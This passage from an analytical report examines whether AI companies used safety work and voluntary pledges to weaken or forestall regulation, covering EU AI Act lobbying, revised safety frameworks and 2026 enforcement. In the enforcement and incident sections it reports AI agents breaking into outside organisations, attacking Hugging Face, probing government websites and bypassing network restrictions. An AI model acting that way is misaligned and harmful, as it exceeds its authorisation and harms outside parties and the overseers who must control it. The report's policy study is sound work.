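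Democrats won a majority in the House in November, and Trahan released her floor version of FRONTIER 16 days after the election. The timing suggests she expected a stronger bargaining position in the new Congress. The Democrats' win doesn't show that either side's spending changed the result, because voters were weighing many other issues and the summer's AI incidents had already made safety more prominent.

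## What did they seek in the European Union?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating, so we can compare what companies asked for with what passed. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission can investigate and fine companies that break these rules. According to Metzinger, industry members of the Commission's expert group had already got the "red lines" removed from its voluntary guidelines, but the lobbying on the Act concerned binding duties.

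### OpenAI's 2022 white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal put strict requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems like software that screens job applicants. In 2022 legislators were considering whether to count general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI thought these models should not count. Three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* and quoted official records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

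OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it accepted that people could put the model, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on the companies that apply a model to a risky use. The argument has some merit, since the same model can draft a party invitation or help decide who gets a loan. But a bank that builds a loan tool on another company's model can test only the finished tool. It can't inspect how the developer trained the model, so a law that binds only the bank leaves nobody responsible for the training.

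The table compares OpenAI's requests with the law.

| OpenAI's request | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Gives these models separate duties, with heavier ones for the most advanced |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for a human's | Has no such category, but chatbots must identify themselves and generated content must carry machine-readable marks |
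| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | Generally exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks |
| Let developers make safety updates without a long official assessment | Requires no official approval before a developer releases or updates a general-purpose model |

OpenAI got most of what it wanted. After the European Parliament approved a version of the Act without the amendment on human-like output, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Much larger companies were lobbying in the same direction, so this doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Legislators also added separate duties for the developers of powerful models, which were lighter than the ones OpenAI had avoided, and OpenAI told TIME that it supported them.

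The white paper is also a rare case of a frontier developer describing its safety work at length while asking for lighter rules. OpenAI described bans on generating images of specific people, notices telling users they are dealing with an AI, and tools for detecting generated images. It called this approach "industry-leading", then objected that "despite measures such as those previously outlined" the law might treat all of its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo reads this as suggesting that the measures should have been enough to avoid the label. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate", and complained that OpenAI boasted about its measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

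This is deflective use, and more direct than Kwon's passing mention of voluntary commitments in the letter on SB 1047. But OpenAI says policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed its systems safely. A Commission source told TIME that OpenAI's staff had said in June that they were doing all they could to reduce the risks, but had not claimed to deserve lighter rules as a result. The measures in the paper were also mostly usage policies and product features, not alignment research.

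A meeting in March 2023 was more closely related to alignment research. OpenAI showed officials ChatGPT's safety features and said developers could adjust an AI's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers had shown users could get around such refusals with the right prompts, so an official who relied on the demonstration could have overestimated the safeguard. The quoted record contains no request from OpenAI for anything in return.

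Critics often contrast this lobbying with Sam Altman's calls for regulation. The white paper came eight months before his Senate testimony, and OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models improved. However, in the month he testified, Altman also said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning.

### Google, Meta and Mistral

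There is less evidence about the other developers. Transformer mentions a report that Google proposed "copy-pasting a phrase" from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations, but doesn't give the phrase or say whether officials used it. If the report is accurate, Google offered its voluntary principles as text for public policy. The recommendations would not have bound anyone, though, and Evers found that the shared language did not last once a law was proposed.

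Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the Act, according to Transformer. The article also cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. These figures measure how much the industry lobbied, but not whether it relied on safety research.

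The most serious attempt to avoid binding duties came from governments. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed to regulate foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Transformer blames the French developer Mistral, saying its close ties to President Emmanuel Macron "almost torpedoed the Act altogether".

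The proposal would have been a clear case of forestalling if it had succeeded. But its supporters mainly argued that strict rules would make it harder for European companies to compete with American ones. Mistral was a young company with little safety research, and it didn't need any to win over a government that wanted a national champion. Negotiators rejected the proposal in December and kept the duties, though they exempted openly released models from some paperwork, which suited Mistral.

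### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model developers in general terms, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that 13 independent experts drew up the code, though the companies could comment on drafts. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which might cause large-scale harm.

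Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, including the level it considers unacceptable. It then tests each model against the framework, secures the model against theft, and sends the Commission a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It must also report serious incidents. Much of this resembles the companies' own frameworks, but the developer has to justify its decisions to a regulator that can reject them.

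The list of systemic risks narrowed during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The final chapter requires every developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether a model poses other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. The four required risks are close to the subjects that frontier developers study most. This could reflect industry influence, or a judgement that better tests exist for those four.

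Signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its obligations under the Act, as TechInformed explains. Signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among those that accepted all of it. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

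Signing is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that privately hoped to weaken the Act would still have reason to sign, because the duties applied to it anyway and signatories could expect easier treatment. Refusing is not strong evidence of deflection either, since a company may object to the copyright chapter and still take catastrophic risks seriously. Meta's refusal is harder to explain this way, because Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

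### Enforcement since August 2026

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

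The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The office also told companies how outside evaluations should work. If a reply is inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

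The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this to a Euronews report that she had not independently verified. If the report is right, it is good evidence of what a binding rule adds to voluntary disclosure, because without the Act the office could only have asked again.

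Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The dispute matters to the charge of deflection because testing a model for dangerous capabilities is safety research. A broad exemption would leave some of the riskiest safety research outside the law, even if nobody intended that, though narrowing it could discourage tests that developers ought to run.

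In December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has yet to show that it can enforce the Act against a large developer, and it has few staff to do so. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

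### What the Omnibus delayed

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Rules for those built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring and credit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, notes that it did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

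The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The Commission had proposed making the delay depend on whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. Its explanation did not include voluntary safety work by frontier developers. In 2022 OpenAI fought to keep its models out of the high-risk category, whose main duties have still not taken effect. The Commission is now questioning the company under a separate category that OpenAI later supported.

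### Whether safety research made a difference

The three companies whose safety papers are cited most, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all signed the full code. So did Amazon, IBM and Mistral, which are less known for such research. Mistral had benefited from the campaign against binding duties less than two years earlier. In November 2026, companies with and without a large body of safety research also signed a voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked teeth.

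The lobbying record doesn't show a difference between the companies based on their research either. OpenAI and Google sought lighter duties for developers of general-purpose models, as Microsoft did. The documents and reports discussed here don't mention Anthropic, but it didn't release a model to the public until March 2023, after much of the lobbying had taken place, so we can't tell whether it would have behaved differently.

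OpenAI's safety research let it give a detailed account of its precautions, which it used in 2022 to argue against the high-risk label. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company published another account in July 2026, days before enforcement began, explaining how its safety work matched the code. Once the law was in force, OpenAI was using its safety work to show compliance instead of arguing for an exemption.

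Companies' warnings about their own technology can also count against them. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that claims about AI's dangers might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

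## Have companies kept the promises they offered in place of law?

When legislators accept a company's promise instead of passing a law, the public is protected only as far as the company keeps it. In the forestalling model, a promise that delivers less than it appears to can leave the public worse off than the law would have. Jason Kwon of OpenAI cited voluntary commitments to the White House when he opposed SB 1047, so it matters whether companies have kept them.

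### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and advancing AI safety research. The companies presented the commitments as a stand-in for law, saying they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

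Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

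OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average for all 16 companies was 53%. xAI had not signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not show this, despite its high overall score.

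These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, but a company that guarded its model weights well without saying so publicly would have scored zero for it. In other respects the scoring was generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, and Meta got credit for protecting children although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway.

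Kwon therefore had a better basis for citing the commitments than most other signatories would have had. But SB 1047 would have bound every developer of a large enough model, and the commitments included no way to check who was keeping them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise but said governments would need to back it with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

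Publishing a document is the easiest of these promises to keep and to check. Eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In February 2025, The Midas Project judged that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept the promise in full (press release reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). This test is strict, since a company fails if it misses a single part.

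The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

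Those industries have had decades to develop their standards, so a low score is not proof of bad faith. But a company that combined the best practice of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by copying their peers. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did. A company may do more or less than it promises, and vague wording makes it hard for an outsider to notice when it does less.

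### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment research by its Superalignment team. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

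The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4% of the new total. OpenAI didn't publish its total computing power or how much of it the team used, so the only evidence that it broke the promise comes from unnamed insiders. A legislator who had relied on the promise would have had no better way to check it.

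### How safety frameworks have changed

Companies can also revise a promise so that they still comply with it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes that substantively altered an existing commitment, 230 (75%) weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The table shows the largest revisions, along with two by Google DeepMind.

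| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

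The 75% figure leaves out new commitments. If we count those as improvements, just under half of all changes weakened a commitment. The counts also give every change the same weight, whether it concerns the date of a report or a pledge to stop training.

Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. Companies omitted about 30% of the changes and described another 34% only in general terms. They omitted or only vaguely described 70% of weakening changes, compared with 52% of strengthening changes. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds when it had deleted a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of research, from one of them. xAI published no account of its revisions.

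Zhu worked alone and used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, for much of the coding. No other person coded the changes independently. Other Claude models largely agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less often on whether the company had announced the change. The finding on whether commitments became weaker is therefore more reliable than the one on announcements, though a human check would make it stronger.

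#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a clause under which the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

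These conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely increased, because anyone it no longer stopped could already have used the rival's model. If the rival reasons the same way about the next competitor, standards fall across the industry, even though each company can defend its own decision. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way.

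Critics of the revision told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had also made previously mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. Zhu found another change missing from OpenAI's 12-item list of changes. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed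 to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

The most likely situation is probably neither of these. If three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. The policy then leaves the decision to Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

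Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they could not persuade governments or other companies to act. The second was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models. On this point it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It added that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

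Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. It also took on new duties, including a public report every three to six months on its models' risks and, in some cases, a review by outside experts. In April it gave the power to approve the reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board.

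*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought the pledge was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The defence is right about the policy's text, but a legislator deciding whether a law was necessary would have cared about the pledge rather than the clause that let the company withdraw it.

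The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic and other companies promised to hold back dangerous models without making this conditional on what competitors did. No government can enforce that pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier revision. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the set of insiders the standard had to stop. Anthropic said the main dangers at that level did not depend on a few employees stealing a model, but no outside body could make it defend that reasoning.

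#### Did effort fall with the threat of law?

The forestalling model predicts that companies will do less when a law becomes less likely. OpenAI's revision fits this prediction, since it came less than seven months after the veto of SB 1047 and after the Trump administration rescinded the executive order that Kwon had cited along with the commitments. But European experts were still drafting the Code of Practice at the time, so the threat of law had not disappeared.

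Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, 16 days after the veto. The timing looks suspicious, but a company can't rewrite such a policy in two weeks, and Anthropic had other reasons to revise it. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

The February 2026 revision is the most interesting case because Anthropic itself named the political climate as a reason. A sceptic would say the company dropped its promise because it no longer had a federal law to avoid. Anthropic says that without a law its rivals are free to carry on, so a pause by one company hurts that company more and achieves less. Both explanations fit the timing, but we would expect the company to keep asking for a law only if Anthropic's is right. It did so that year, supporting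 mandatory audits in Illinois and giving money to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This favours Anthropic's explanation, though the weakness of the company's draft federal bill counts somewhat against it.

Either way, the promise was gone, and Congress had passed no law to replace it. A pledge that a company will keep only if its competitors are also restrained is a poor substitute for a law, because a law would restrain those competitors.

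California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, complicates the test because it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate document, which may avoid this problem. Zhu found that 78% of the changes made to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect weakened them, compared with 72% of those made afterwards. There were too few revisions in either period for the difference to show whether the law made frameworks better or worse.

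### The costs companies bore in 2026

That summer, both companies held back work that they could have continued. On 7 August, OpenAI paused activities involving its new model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, it said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The run restarted ten days later.

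OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring is a better sign of seriousness than the earlier promise of 20% for alignment, because it is a recurring expense that competitors without it avoid. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release, so in this case the company's framework did constrain it.

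Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

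Almost all of these steps followed incidents that had become public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. Anthropic's pause came after it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced its September pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India, however, attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September.

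The exceptions are partial. OpenAI's tests of Astra prompted the first August pause, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said its changes were not solely a response to that attack. Internal tests also prompted the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but by then a senator had opened an investigation of the company and the Federal Trade Commission was examining several developers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a commercial risk, so OpenAI might have held it back even without concern for the public.

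The incidents alarmed the companies and made a law more likely, so the timing of the precautions fits both sincere concern and deflection. We can't yet tell whether the precautions will outlast the political pressure, because it hasn't faded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

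The incidents also show the limits of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, but the company reported them at the end of July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Either Anthropic's monitoring was too poor to catch the breaches sooner, or the company knew about them earlier and the public waited, possibly three months or more, to find out. A legal deadline for reporting would help prevent such delays but would do little to improve monitoring.

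### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of AI. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" without making a similar pledge. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

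An evaluator who works inside a company can see failed tests and warnings that managers ignored, which would fill much of the gap that Wang and colleagues found in what companies disclose. The commitment could also hurt the company, which can't be sure what the evaluator will find. But a company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluators keeps most of the control. Amodei's essay also asked Congress to require audits, so he was not offering the evaluators in place of a law. His promise therefore differs from Kwon's use of the White House commitments in 2024.

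### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

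Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, and they scored an average of 71% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The researchers had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company and open to public verification. An external auditor could provide public verification if it publishes its findings and the company can't replace it for doing so.

When the companies signed the accord, the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House and New York's RAISE Act was three months from taking effect. The FRONTIER Act would have required outside audits by law, and a lawmaker who wanted to avoid a vote on it could have cited the accord as a reason.

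OpenAI and Amodei had both called for binding rules earlier that month, which doesn't fit a simple story of deflection. But Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord may therefore have served as an alternative to regulation more for the White House than for those two companies. In 2018, Ben Wagner accused the European Commission of using ethics guidelines in a similar way.

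So far the accord has not held back the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's November rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If Congress passes the bill and Trump vetoes it, arguing that the companies have already promised to police themselves, his veto would be much more direct evidence that such promises forestall regulation than anything in Newsom's veto of SB 1047.
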